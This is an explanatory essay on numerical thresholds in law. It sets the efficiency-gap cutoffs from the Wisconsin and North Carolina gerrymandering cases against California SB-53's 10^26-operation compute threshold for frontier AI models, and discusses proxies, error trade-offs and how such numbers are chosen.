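# Numerical thresholds in law: the efficiency gap cutoffs and the design of compute and capability thresholds for AI

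## What a numerical threshold does in law

A numerical threshold, or cutoff, is a number at which legal treatment changes. Speed limits and voting ages are examples. Lawmakers and litigants also propose thresholds for quantities that most people never see, such as a statistic computed from election returns or the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

In 2015 twelve Wisconsin voters sued state election officials over the districts for the State Assembly. They accused the legislature of gerrymandering, or drawing district boundaries to favour one party or group. A party that controls the map can pack its opponents' voters into a few districts, where they win by far more than they need, and spread the rest thinly across districts that they lose. The voters measured the result with the efficiency gap, which is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes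 cast. A wasted vote is one for a losing candidate, or one that a winning candidate did not need. They proposed that courts presume a map unconstitutional if its drafters intended a partisan advantage and its gap exceeded 7 percent, a figure from their expert's study of past elections. The Wisconsin map had a gap of 13 percent in the Republicans' favour in 2012 and 10 percent in 2014, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *Whitford v. Gill* (2016).

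Ten years after that lawsuit began, California's legislators set a numerical threshold for artificial intelligence. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In ordinary usage, the term means one of the most capable models of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, the stage at which a developer's computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. FLOPs here count total operations, although similar abbreviations appear in ratings of how many operations a chip performs per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second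 would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days.

Both numbers turn a continuous quantity into a yes or a no, but they were meant to serve different purposes. The Wisconsin voters wanted a 7 percent efficiency gap to count as proof of an injury, in a case that could end with judges striking down a map. In California, a developer above 10^26 operations must give certain documents to the public and the state, whether or not its model has ever harmed anyone.

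### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the test in advance (drive no faster than 55 miles an hour), while a standard leaves judgment for the case (drive at a reasonable speed). A numerical threshold is about as pure a rule as one can write. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the difference as one of timing. With a rule, a legislature or agency decides how fast is too fast on a given road before anyone drives, whereas with a standard a court decides afterwards, one driver at a time.

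A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because its drafters must study the problem before committing to an answer. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to guess what it requires and courts have to decide. A rule is therefore more likely to be cheaper overall when the same question recurs often. Suppose a rule costs D more to draft than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it. After n applications, the rule is cheaper if n × s is greater than D. If, hypothetically, the extra drafting costs $2 million and each application saves $20,000, the break-even point is 100 applications.

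District maps are a fair candidate for a numerical rule by that reckoning. States redraw them after each census, every ten years, and the Wisconsin voters' expert, the political scientist Simon Jackman, collected 786 state legislative elections held under 206 different maps since 1972. Few companies train frontier AI models, but a compute threshold could still be applied often, because developers would use it outside lawsuits. They need to know before each large training run whether the statute will cover it. The case for a fixed compute figure is weaker on drafting, because legislators have to repeat that work whenever the figure goes out of date.

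Kaplow also argues that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to act on it than people who must predict a later judgment. Federal courts had no agreed test for partisan gerrymandering in 2015, so a mapmaker could not know how much advantage was too much. A 7 percent line would have settled that, and the Wisconsin drafters, who already had a partisan score for the areas they were assigning to districts, could have checked each draft against it with little extra work. A mapmaker who wanted all the advantage the law allowed could use the same check to aim for 6.9 percent.

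Kaplow distinguished how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, and only the timing separates rules from standards. The common complaint that rules are crude is about their lack of detail. A single number is crude because it is simple, but legislators who want a closer fit can add conditions and still fix all of them in advance. The California Legislature did this when it reserved the heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

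### What crossing the line can mean

The strongest kind of threshold is a conclusive test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives the example of the US limit on lead in the accessible parts of children's products, which is 100 parts per million. A toy that tests at 150 parts per million is over the limit, and a court need not ask whether it has made any child ill.

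The Wisconsin voters asked for a weaker rule, a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion the law draws from a fact unless the affected party disproves it. Once the voters had shown intent and a gap above 7 percent, the burden of proof would have passed to the state. The state could still have saved its map by showing that the gap necessarily resulted from a legitimate policy or was inevitable given where the parties' supporters live.

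A safe harbour is a range within which the law treats conduct as lawful without further inquiry. Federal workplace-safety rules, for instance, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping logs of injuries and illnesses. The constitutional rule on the population of state legislative districts is not quite a safe harbour. If a map's maximum population deviation is under 10 percent, courts presume the map constitutional, but a challenger may try to prove otherwise. Above 10 percent, the state must justify the deviation.

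A court can also treat a number as one piece of evidence among several. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin used the efficiency gap this way when it ruled two to one against the Wisconsin map, in a judgment the Supreme Court vacated in 2018. The majority considered the gap together with evidence of the drafters' intent and the state's justifications, and remarked that this map was not "at the statistical margins". When a statistic is only evidence, a small difference in its value need not decide the case.

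A developer may lawfully cross California's 10^26 threshold, but doing so triggers reporting duties. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer is also above the revenue threshold, it must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature defined these as risks of contributing to harm above either of two thresholds in a single incident of certain kinds: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

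### Proxies and their errors

Legislators count training compute, which is harmless in itself, because it is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the law is meant to address. Bommasani and colleagues observe that policymakers have used it to stand for some combination of greater capabilities, greater risk of misuse and greater harm once people adopt a model. These do not always increase together. A very capable model that few people can use may do less damage than a middling one in every office. The efficiency gap is also a proxy, standing for a lasting handicap that mapmakers have placed on one party's voters.

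A threshold based on a proxy can produce false positives, which are harmless cases it catches, and false negatives, which are harmful cases it misses. Wisconsin's lawyers offered possible examples of both. For false positives, they pointed to maps with large efficiency gaps that courts, commissions or divided governments had drawn, so no single party had designed them for its own gain. For false negatives, they pointed to several congressional maps that were widely regarded as gerrymanders but had gaps that were small or even favoured the other party. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin did not consider these examples a serious problem. It reasoned that a challenge to a court-drawn map would fail because the challengers could not prove partisan intent.

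That is a good answer on false positives, but the court's answer on false negatives was weaker. It said that a challenge to a map with egregious intent and a low gap would also fail, because the challengers could not prove an effect. This result is a false negative only if the efficiency gap fails to capture the harm of gerrymandering, which was the point in dispute.

The California Legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that its threshold may come to miss harmful cases, because models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. It added that new legislation may then be necessary. The act encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to.

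Raising a cutoff catches fewer harmless cases but misses more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Adding a second requirement, such as proof of intent, similarly spares innocent mapmakers but also guilty ones who left no record. To reduce both kinds of error, a drafter needs a proxy that correlates more closely with the harm.

### Whether the exact number is arbitrary

Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries. A model that took 1.01 × 10^26 operations to train is not noticeably more dangerous than one that took 0.99 × 10^26. In Wisconsin's 99-seat Assembly, a single seat changes the efficiency gap by about one percentage point, so one close race can move a map across a 7 percent threshold. Sean Trende, an expert witness who criticised the measure at trial, calculated that 600 more Democratic votes in two districts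 would have cut Wisconsin's gap by more than two points, to about 9.5 percent. That is still above 7 percent, but the same reduction would bring a map that started at 8 percent below the threshold.

This objection is weak against 7 percent in particular because it applies to every other number too. If the line were at 8 percent, maps at 7.9 and 8.1 would be just as alike. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made the classic reply in a 1928 dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman*. He argued that when there has to be a line and logic cannot fix it precisely, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is very far from any reasonable mark.

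The law sometimes doesn't need a cutoff. A fee can rise smoothly with the quantity, and a judge can weigh a statistic without one. But some legal consequences are all or nothing, such as whether a company owes the state a report or whether an election goes ahead under a disputed map. In those cases somebody will end up drawing a line, and if legislators don't, judges or regulators will do it case by case.

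If a line is necessary, the remaining question is whether the chosen number falls within a defensible range. A threshold below that range would cover many harmless cases, and one above it would miss cases that nearly everyone considers harmful. Evidence may establish the ends of the range only roughly. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, while President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used a figure ten times as high, 10^26, though the two also attached different duties to their thresholds. A drafter should be able to explain why a compute figure is not a hundred times higher or lower, but nobody can explain why it is not 3 percent higher. Within the range, a round number is slightly better because it is easy to remember.

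This tolerance has limits, because a sharp line does harm when many cases fall close to it and crossing it has serious consequences. People who land just on the wrong side then take little comfort in knowing that some line was necessary.

### The drafter's choices

Legislators first have to choose which quantity to measure, and the choice should follow from the law's purpose. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that head count or revenue may be the natural measure if a legislature wants to shelter start-ups, while test results fit better if it wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability. A duty that applies during training also cannot depend on a number that is known only later. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can test a model only once the model exists and can learn its effects on the public only after release.

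The drafter should choose the legal effect next, before the value, because it determines how serious each error is. A false positive under California's statute subjects a developer to some paperwork and public scrutiny. Under a flat prohibition at the same figure, the developer would lose the model. A value that is sensible for a reporting duty may be indefensible for a ban, so a drafter who picks the number first can't judge whether it is suitable.

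After deciding a threshold's effect and value, the drafter must say how to measure it. Experts for the Wisconsin voters calculated the 2012 efficiency gap in two ways. Kenneth Mayer counted wasted votes district by district and got 11.69 percent, while Jackman used a shortcut that assumes equal turnout in every district and got 13 percent. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin preferred the full count but saw no need to reject the shortcut, since both results were historically large. For a map near 7 percent, the choice of formula could have decided the case. The California Legislature addressed a similar ambiguity by defining a model's total training compute to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

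The last choice is how to revise the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating its value, because a quantity that is a good proxy today may not remain one. An earlier version of the California bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Amendments removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The National Law Review reports that the state's Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year and may recommend updates. The figure stays at 10^26 unless the legislature votes to change it.

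## Choosing a number from past elections: the efficiency gap

The political scientist Eric McGhee published the efficiency gap in 2014 under the name "relative wasted votes." He then worked with Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a law professor, to turn it into a legal test. In *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap* (2015), they proposed that courts presume a map unconstitutional if its gap was likely to last and reached 8 percent for a state legislature or two seats for a congressional delegation. The 7 percent in the Wisconsin lawsuit came from Simon Jackman's separate study of similar data.

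### Counting wasted votes

Suppose a state has five districts with 100 votes each. Party A wins four of them by 55 to 45 and loses the fifth by 30 to 70. A winner needs 50 votes, ignoring the extra vote that breaks a tie.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Wasted by A | Wasted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of districts 1 to 4 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| District 5 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Whole state | 250 | 250 | 50 | 200 |

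Party B wastes 150 more votes than party A. Dividing 150 by the 500 votes cast gives an efficiency gap of 30 percent in A's favour. The parties have equal support, but A holds four of the five seats.

Jackman's shortcut for districts with equal turnout gives the same answer. Each seat that a party wins uses up half of one district's votes, and the party wastes all its other votes. So if there are n districts with T votes each and A wins s of them, A wastes its total vote minus s × T/2, while B wastes its total vote minus (n − s) × T/2. Subtracting A's waste from B's and dividing by all nT votes leaves:

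efficiency gap = (seat share − 50) − 2 × (vote share − 50)

Both shares are party A's, in percent, and a positive result means the map favours A. In the example the formula gives (80 − 50) − 2 × (50 − 50), which is 30 again. The result is also the share of seats that A holds beyond what it would have if both parties wasted the same number of votes. Here that is 30 percent of five seats, or 1.5 seats.

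Bernstein and Duchin (2017) point out in *A formula goes to court* that the short form depends only on the statewide totals of votes and seats, not on how voters are arranged across districts. Two maps with the same totals get the same score, even if one of them heavily packs and cracks both parties' voters. A district that splits 75 to 25 wastes 25 votes on each side, so a map made up entirely of such districts scores zero. The efficiency gap therefore measures one party's advantage over the other and doesn't show whether elections are competitive.

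### Eight percent and two seats

To find out what efficiency gaps were normal, Stephanopoulos and McGhee calculated them for elections from 1972 to 2012. They covered 120 congressional maps, from states that had at least eight districts at some point in the period, and 167 maps for the lower houses of state legislatures. When only one party ran a candidate, they estimated how the district would have voted in a contested race, because counting the result as 100 percent to nothing would have greatly inflated the winner's wasted votes.

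"Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap" rejects a cutoff of zero because the Supreme Court had said that some partisanship in drawing districts is lawful, and because almost every past map would have failed. It instead proposes cutoffs that only unusually skewed maps had exceeded. A gap of two seats put a congressional map among the most skewed 14 percent, and a gap of 8 percent put a state house map among the most skewed 12 percent. Both cutoffs are about 1.5 standard deviations from the average (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread).

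The data give no reason to choose exactly 1.5 standard deviations. Stephanopoulos and McGhee also considered a cutoff of 10 percent for state houses, which would have matched the 10 percent that courts use for differences in district population. Only 5 percent of past maps had gaps that large. The two rejected 10 percent because the match was a coincidence and the state house test would have been much laxer than the congressional one. The 8 percent cutoff therefore rests partly on consistency with the congressional cutoff of two seats, which is a round number.

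A second calculation gives the cutoffs some independent support. It estimates how large the gap in a map's first election had to be for the map to have only a 10 percent chance of favouring the other party in any of the decade's four remaining elections. The answers were again roughly two seats and 8 percent, though the 10 percent figure was also a choice.

A large gap in one election may be a fluke, so "Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap" adds a swing test. The test uses a range that covers four out of five of the shifts in states' votes over the life of past maps, which is 5.5 percentage points in either direction for state houses and 7.5 for Congress. An analyst shifts the actual result in every district by up to that much and recalculates the gap each time. The presumption against the map applies only if the gap never reaches zero.

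The five-district map has a gap of 30 percent but fails this test, so under the 2015 proposal a court would not presume it unlawful. If every district moves 5.5 points towards party B, A's share in its four winning districts drops from 55 to 49.5 percent and A loses all four. The gap becomes (0 − 50) − 2 × (44.5 − 50) = −39, or 39 percent in B's favour.

In 2012 seven congressional maps had gaps of at least two seats, all favouring Republicans. The maps in Michigan, North Carolina and Texas failed the swing test because plausible swings could have reversed the advantage, which left those in Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. Among state house maps, 14 had gaps of at least 8 percent, and 13 of those, including Wisconsin's, passed the test.

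### Seven percent

In the Wisconsin report, Jackman chose a cutoff meant to identify maps whose skew would last. He asked whether the gap in a map's first election predicted which party later gaps would favour. He settled on 7 percent because relatively few maps began with a gap that large, and most of those went on favouring the same party. He reported that, at that cutoff, courts would either leave a map alone or strike it down with good reason to expect a lasting skew in 95 percent of cases.

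That figure makes the test look better than it is, because it includes all the maps that the test never flags. Suppose a cutoff flags 20 maps out of 100 and is wrong about five of those 20. It has handled 95 percent of the maps acceptably, but a quarter of the flagged states would go to court by mistake, and that is the error rate a judge needs when deciding about a flagged map.

Jackman gave that kind of number for congressional maps in a later report, which forms part of the League of Women Voters of North Carolina's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 26(a)(2) Expert Disclosures* (2017). (Stephanopoulos was one of the League's lawyers.) The report covers 512 statewide results from 1972 to 2016. It treats a flag as correct if the average gap in the map's later elections favours the same party as the first one did. The error rates depend heavily on the cutoff:

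- At 12 percent, the test flags 23 percent of maps. Of those, 12.5 percent later lean the other way on average.
- At 15 percent, it flags only 12.5 percent of maps. But 76 percent of the maps it leaves alone also keep leaning the way they started.

This definition of a correct flag is generous, because it includes a map that has a gap of 12 percent in its first election and then averages half a percent in the same direction.

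Jackman chose a cutoff based on when a gap mattered politically. He set it at the point where a party's seat total was closer to one seat away from the historical norm than to no seats away, which was about 8 percent for states with seven to 15 congressional districts. On durability alone, he could have recommended 3 percent, because among maps drawn since 2000, none that began with a gap above 3 percent later reversed its average direction.

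Jackman then raised the threshold from 8 to 12 percent, because large gaps in a map's first election are usually partly due to luck and tend to shrink. In maps since 2000, a Republican advantage had to start at about 10 percent for the gap to average 8 percent later, while a Democratic advantage had to start at about 14. Jackman called 12 a compromise. He recommended 7.5 percent for states with more than 15 districts and left out states with fewer than seven.

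The same expert, using the same general method, recommended 7 percent for state legislatures and 12 percent for most of the congressional delegations he studied. The two recommendations are consistent because the institutions differ and each threshold was meant to predict something different. The 7 percent figure is therefore of little use to a drafter who doesn't know what it was meant to predict.

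### When one seat is too large a step

If the statewide vote stays the same, moving one seat from one party to the other changes the gap by 1/n, where n is the number of seats. The lower houses of state legislatures range from 40 members in Alaska to 400 in New Hampshire, so one seat changes the gap by between 0.25 and 2.5 percentage points. Congressional delegations are much smaller. In a state with eight districts, one seat changes the gap by 12.5 points.

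Suppose the parties in that state each win half the vote. If they take four seats each, the gap is zero. If one close race goes the other way, the split is five to three and the gap is about 12.5 percent. No score in between is possible at that share of the vote, so a single race can move a map from zero to well over an 8 percent cutoff, and also over the 12 percent that Jackman recommended for states of this size.

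In smaller states, there may be no acceptable result. If a party wins 55 percent of the vote in a state with four districts, two seats give a gap of 10 percent against it and three give a gap of 15 percent in its favour, so every possible map fails an 8 percent cutoff. Bernstein and Duchin counted 21 states with four or fewer congressional districts, and considered the measure far too coarse for many states.

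Stephanopoulos and McGhee had dealt with much of this by leaving small delegations out of their data and stating the congressional cutoff in seats. They did so mainly because parties compete for a majority of the whole House of Representatives, so a map's importance depends on how many seats it adds to the national total. An 8 percent gap adds far more seats in California than in Connecticut. A two-seat cutoff also prevents a single close race from moving a map from a gap of zero to above the cutoff.

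A drawback of the two-seat cutoff is that it is stricter for larger states. Two seats are 25 percent of an eight-seat delegation but under 4 percent of California's 53. The two-seat and 8 percent cutoffs are equal at 25 seats. Below that size, the two-seat rule gives a mapmaker more room than an 8 percent rule would, and the smallest states have the most room. That may be right if the harm is to the balance of power in Washington. It is harder to defend to a voter in an eight-seat state whose party has lost one seat to the mapmaker, because that loss is 12.5 percent of the delegation but still falls below the two-seat cutoff.

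### The built-in seat bonus

Because the short formula multiplies a party's vote lead by 2, the gap is zero only when the party's lead in seats is twice its lead in votes. A party with 60 percent of the vote therefore needs 70 percent of the seats. If it has 60 percent of the seats instead, the formula gives 10 − 20, a gap of 10 percent against it. Most people would call that result fair, yet it exceeds the 8 percent cutoff. Bernstein and Duchin regard this as the most serious fault in the measure.

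Stephanopoulos and McGhee knew about this implication and accepted it. Elections in single-member districts usually give the larger party a bonus in seats, and scholars had not agreed on how big the bonus should be. Requiring equal waste sets its size, because a party then gains two percentage points of seats for each additional point of votes. This also had a legal advantage over requiring proportionality. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the Constitution does not require seats in proportion to votes, so a proportionality test would have been easy to dismiss.

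Past election results give the ratio some support. In Jackman's data for the League of Women Voters of North Carolina, each extra point of the vote brought an average of 2.36 extra points of seats. Bernstein and Duchin reply, correctly, that how elections have turned out doesn't show how they should turn out. The historical average is also somewhat above 2. At 2.36, a party with 60 percent of the vote would typically win 73.6 percent of the seats and have an efficiency gap of 3.6 percent. An ordinary result would therefore use up nearly half of the 8 percent allowance.

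The dispute matters much less when the parties are evenly matched. If a party wins 52 percent of the vote, a proportional share of seats produces a gap of only 2 percent, so a map with a gap of 10 or 13 percent is skewed by either standard. The two-to-one ratio is therefore a strong objection to applying a single cutoff nationwide, but not to using the measure in a closely divided state like Wisconsin.

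Because of the bonus, the cutoff can also miss lopsided results. Cover (2018), in *Quantifying Partisan Gerrymandering* (*Stanford Law Review*), observed that a party with 59 percent of the vote can hold 75 percent of the seats and stay under the 8 percent cutoff. The formula gives 25 − 18, or 7 percent. Three-quarters of the seats is enough to override vetoes and end filibusters. A party with 71 percent of the vote could take every seat and have an efficiency gap of exactly 8 percent.

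Stephanopoulos and McGhee had discussed only the extreme version of this objection, in which a party with more than 75 percent of the vote wins every seat and still appears to be at a disadvantage. They answered that such lopsided results are very rare, with none in state legislative elections since 1982 and 18 out of 800 in congressional ones. This does not meet the objection, because 59 percent of the vote is an ordinary landslide. They could reply that the party would get 68 percent of the seats under equal waste, so 75 percent of the seats is only a moderate excess. But that reply will persuade only someone who already accepts the two-to-one ratio.

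Cover was also concerned about maps with gaps below the cutoff. The 2015 proposal presumes these maps valid and provides no procedure for overcoming that presumption, so a mapmaker could use safe districts to shut out the minority party and be protected by a low score. Cover thought the gap was useful evidence in cases like Wisconsin's, but argued that courts should not define a gerrymander by it.

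### Gaps that move from one election to the next

McGhee's own earlier research found the gap unstable. Allowing for other factors, a map whose gap was ten points larger in one election tended to have a gap only 2.3 points larger in the next. Bernstein and Duchin trace much of this instability to close races. If a district splits 51 votes to 49, nearly all the wasted votes belong to the losing party, but if two voters switch sides, nearly all of them belong to the other party. When every district is close, a late shift in opinion can give one party most of the seats. The map then counts as unfair under the formula, even though it was as competitive as possible.

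Stephanopoulos and McGhee reply that elections are volatile and that an accurate measure should reflect this. They point out that 59 of their 120 congressional maps favoured each party at different times. Their remedy is the swing test, which protects competitive maps from the presumption but also protects some aggressive gerrymanders. A mapmaker who wants as many seats as possible spreads the party's own voters thinly, which leaves narrow margins that a large enough swing would overturn.

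North Carolina's congressional map may be an example. In 2012 Democrats won 50.9 percent of the vote and four of the 13 seats, a gap of 21.4 percent in the Republicans' favour. The map passed the swing test, but its gap in 2014 was 21.1 percent, according to Jackman's figures for the League of Women Voters of North Carolina. This does not prove the test wrong, because the Democrats' share of the vote fell to 46.2 percent that year and the map never faced the swing that might have removed the Republicans' advantage. The state used a new but similar map in 2016. Testing whether an advantage could disappear within a decade does not help voters who have already lived with it for two elections.

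### Where the voters live

A gap can also arise unintentionally. In many states, Democrats live close together in cities, where their candidates win by huge margins, while Republicans are spread more evenly. Compact districts drawn there without regard to party would waste more Democratic votes than Republican ones. Wisconsin's lawyers made this argument and cited research by the political scientist Jowei Chen, as Chen (2016) noted when asking to take part in the case.

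Stephanopoulos and McGhee offered two answers. The first was historical. Over the four decades, the average state house gap favoured Republicans by only 0.32 percent, and several maps strongly favoured Democrats. If geography imposed a large handicap everywhere, the average gap should be larger.

The long average conceals a shift towards Republicans, though. State house maps favoured Democrats by about 1.5 percent in the 1970s and 1980s, then Republicans by 1 percent in the 1990s, 2.1 percent in the 2000s and 3.7 percent in 2012. Researchers disagree about the cause. Jackman attributed the recent change in congressional gaps to Republican control of mapmaking in more states. Stephanopoulos and McGhee thought that more severe gerrymandering could not explain the movement before 2012, because the average size of gaps had hardly changed, and they listed where voters live among the possible reasons.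 If a neutral map in some state now leaned 3 points towards Republicans, Republican mapmakers could shift it 5 points in their favour before reaching an 8 percent cutoff, while Democratic mapmakers could shift it 11.

Their second answer is better because it deals with one state at a time. When a state tries to rebut the presumption by pointing to its geography, the challengers can defeat that excuse by drawing a map that meets the state's goals with a smaller gap. Bernstein and Duchin favoured going further and having computers generate hundreds of thousands of lawful maps for comparison. The benchmark would then come from the particular state instead of from past elections nationwide, although somebody would still have to decide how far from the typical map is too far.

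### From unusual to unlawful

A cutoff taken from past elections can show that a map is rare and that its skew will probably last. Neither fact makes the map unlawful, because the historical record includes five decades of gerrymanders and so reflects what mapmakers have done rather than what they should have done. If skewed maps became common, a cutoff recalculated at the same percentile would rise and allow more of them. This was already a practical concern in 2012, when the average size of state house gaps was 6.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent over the previous four decades.

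The statistics also don't measure motive. Stephanopoulos and McGhee defined gerrymandering by its effects alone, while the Wisconsin voters added proof of intent to their own test. Data from more elections would make the estimates more precise, but it would not settle whether a large and lasting disadvantage violates the Constitution if nobody meant to cause it, which is a legal question.

Stephanopoulos and McGhee did not insist that courts adopt their figures immediately. The Supreme Court had gradually reached its 10 percent threshold for population differences. Between 1967 and 1975 it struck down state maps with deviations of 20, 26 and 34 percent and upheld others at 8 and 10, and only later described 10 percent as the threshold. Judges could have treated the efficiency gap the same way, by striking down the most extreme maps first and setting an exact threshold after they had seen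 some cases near it.

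## How courts and legislatures treated the efficiency gap cutoffs

No federal court adopted an efficiency gap of 7 percent, or of any other size, as the line between lawful and unlawful maps. The Wisconsin trial judges came closest in 2016. The Supreme Court set their judgment aside in 2018 and closed the federal courts to partisan gerrymandering cases a year later, which left the choice of cutoffs to state courts and legislatures.

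### Wisconsin: a map well over the line

The majority on the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin relied mainly on how many seats each party won with its share of the vote. In 2012 Democrats won 51.4 percent of the vote and 39 of the Assembly's 99 seats. Two years later Republicans won 52 percent and 63 seats, 24 more than Democrats had won with nearly the same share.

The majority then used the efficiency gap to corroborate this. Because the 2012 gap was six points above the proposed cutoff, the judges wrote that they "need not reach the propriety of the 7% number", and they did not settle on any value that would make a map presumptively unconstitutional. That was a reasonable way to decide one extreme case, but it gave mapmakers in other states no guidance on how large a gap courts would allow.

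Judge William Griesbach did discuss the 7 percent cutoff in his dissent. He accepted Jackman's finding that a map with a gap above 7 percent rarely goes on to favour the other party, but he saw no reason why that should decide when courts step in. A map's gap could start at 8 percent and fall to 2 percent at the next election without switching sides, and by then the map would treat the parties almost equally. Under Wisconsin's previous map, which a court had drawn, the gap ranged from 4 to 12 percent in the Republicans' favour during the 2000s. Griesbach would have required the voters challenging the new map to show that large gaps of 6 or 7 percent were likely to last.

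Jackman's own estimates support this criticism. He expected a map with an initial Republican gap of 7 percent to average about 5.3 percent over its life, and Wisconsin's map, which started at 13.3 percent, to average 9.5 percent. On a straight line between those two estimates, a map would have to start at about 9.5 percent to average 7 percent. A 10 percent cutoff would therefore have met much of Griesbach's objection, and Wisconsin's 2012 gap would still have exceeded the cutoff.

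Raising the cutoff does less to address his point about geography. Wisconsin's court-drawn map of the 2000s had an average gap of 7.6 percent, so even a map drawn there without partisan intent could exceed the proposed line. The majority responded with evidence from other Wisconsin maps. Kenneth Mayer, one of the voters' experts, had drawn an alternative with a gap of only 2.2 percent, although he ignored where sitting legislators lived. The Republican drafters had also produced several maps that met the state's legitimate goals with a smaller partisan advantage, so geography could not explain why they chose a more lopsided one.

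### The Supreme Court asks whose injury the gap measures

The justices unanimously vacated the judgment in June 2018. They held that voters who complained of a statewide injury had not shown standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Gill v. Whitford*. The Congressional Research Service's *Partisan Gerrymandering* (2018) explains that a voter who says a map has diluted his vote must show harm in his own district.

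William Whitford, the retired law professor the case is named after, lived in a heavily Democratic district in Madison. Under his own side's alternative map, he would have lived in a nearly identical district. Wisconsin could therefore have an efficiency gap of 13 percent without the map affecting the weight of his vote.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court "need not doubt the plaintiffs' math", as quoted on the law blog Althouse (2018). He objected that the gap is an average, which describes how parties fare and not what happens to a given citizen. This objection would have been just as strong at a gap of 30 percent as at 7 percent. SCOTUSblog noted that the Court did not rule on whether the efficiency gap was valid. The Court sent the case back so that the voters could try to prove harm district by district.

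Justice Elena Kagan, writing for herself and three colleagues, suggested that members of a party might instead argue that a gerrymander burdened their freedom to organise across the whole state. A statewide statistic would suit that argument better, but the Court ended the federal litigation before anyone could win on it.

### "How much is too much?"

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. The main case came from North Carolina, where a Republican committee chairman had said openly that he wanted ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones because he did not believe an eleven-to-two map was possible.

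Roberts, writing for the majority, did not dispute that the map was partisan. He argued that a court must first decide what a fair map is. Fairness might mean more competitive districts, seats roughly in line with votes, or respect for traditional criteria such as keeping towns together. These aims conflict, and he found nothing in the Constitution that chooses among them. Only after choosing could a court ask, "How much is too much?" For example, if the statewide vote pointed to a split of five seats to three, the court would have to decide whether six to two was lawful. It could not simply forbid all partisanship, because earlier decisions had allowed some.

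He also doubted that anyone could predict how long a party's advantage would last, and Jackman had based his 7 percent cutoff on such predictions. In the Court's two leading cases, Democrats challenged maps in Indiana and Pennsylvania, lost, and then gained seats under those same maps. Two examples are weak evidence against Jackman's study, which covered 206 maps and already allowed for some reversals, but they are better evidence that judges should be cautious about forecasts for a single state.

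In dissent, Kagan argued that judges could recognise an extreme case without a universal number. She favoured having a computer draw thousands of maps under the state's own rules, without partisan data, and seeing where the real map fell among them. Jowei Chen, whose research Wisconsin had cited in its defence, produced 3,000 such maps for North Carolina, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the legislature's map. Kagan answered the question of how much is too much with "This much is too much." She pointed out that courts often decide whether a harm is substantial without stating a percentage.

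Roberts responded by asking whether a map 20, 40 or 60 percent away from the median computer-drawn map would be acceptable. He thought judges could apply words like "substantial" in antitrust law because a long legal tradition had given them meaning, but that no such tradition existed for distance from a median map.

Kagan's argument is stronger for North Carolina, whose map would have failed under any plausible cutoff. Her approach would have given less guidance to a legislator drafting the next map, who would have known only that the most extreme result was forbidden. Later cases might have narrowed the uncertainty, as they did for differences in district population. The majority was unwilling to let judges begin that process without a constitutional definition of fairness.

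### Seven percent in North Carolina

*Rucho* left state courts free to apply their own constitutions. The North Carolina Supreme Court did so in *Harper v. Hall* (2022), striking down the legislature's new maps by four votes to three. It also suggested that courts could presume a map lawful if its efficiency gap was below 7 percent and there was no contrary evidence.

The Wisconsin voters had wanted 7 percent to be the point where suspicion began. In North Carolina, it was the upper limit of what courts would normally accept. Someone could defend the figure for one use and reject it for the other, since a gap of 8 percent might justify examining a map more closely without presuming it unlawful.

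In November 2022, North Carolina elected seven members of Congress from each party under a map that a trial court had adopted. Republicans also won a majority on the state Supreme Court. In April 2023 the new majority overruled *Harper*, ending the court's use of the 7 percent figure after 14 months. It held, much as Roberts had, that partisan gerrymandering claims were political questions. The judges objected to courts deciding these claims, not to the 7 percent figure. The legislature then drew another map, under which Republicans won ten seats and Democrats won four in 2024.

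### Seven percent or one seat

Senator Joe Manchin and several other Democrats wrote the Freedom to Vote Act in 2021, after Republicans had blocked a broader elections bill, according to the Center for American Progress. The act would have banned congressional maps that materially favoured a party, whether by intent or in effect. The Campaign Legal Center's *What The Freedom To Vote Act Means for Partisan Gerrymandering* argues that the ban had to cover effect as well as intent, because legislators would stop announcing their motives once those motives were illegal.

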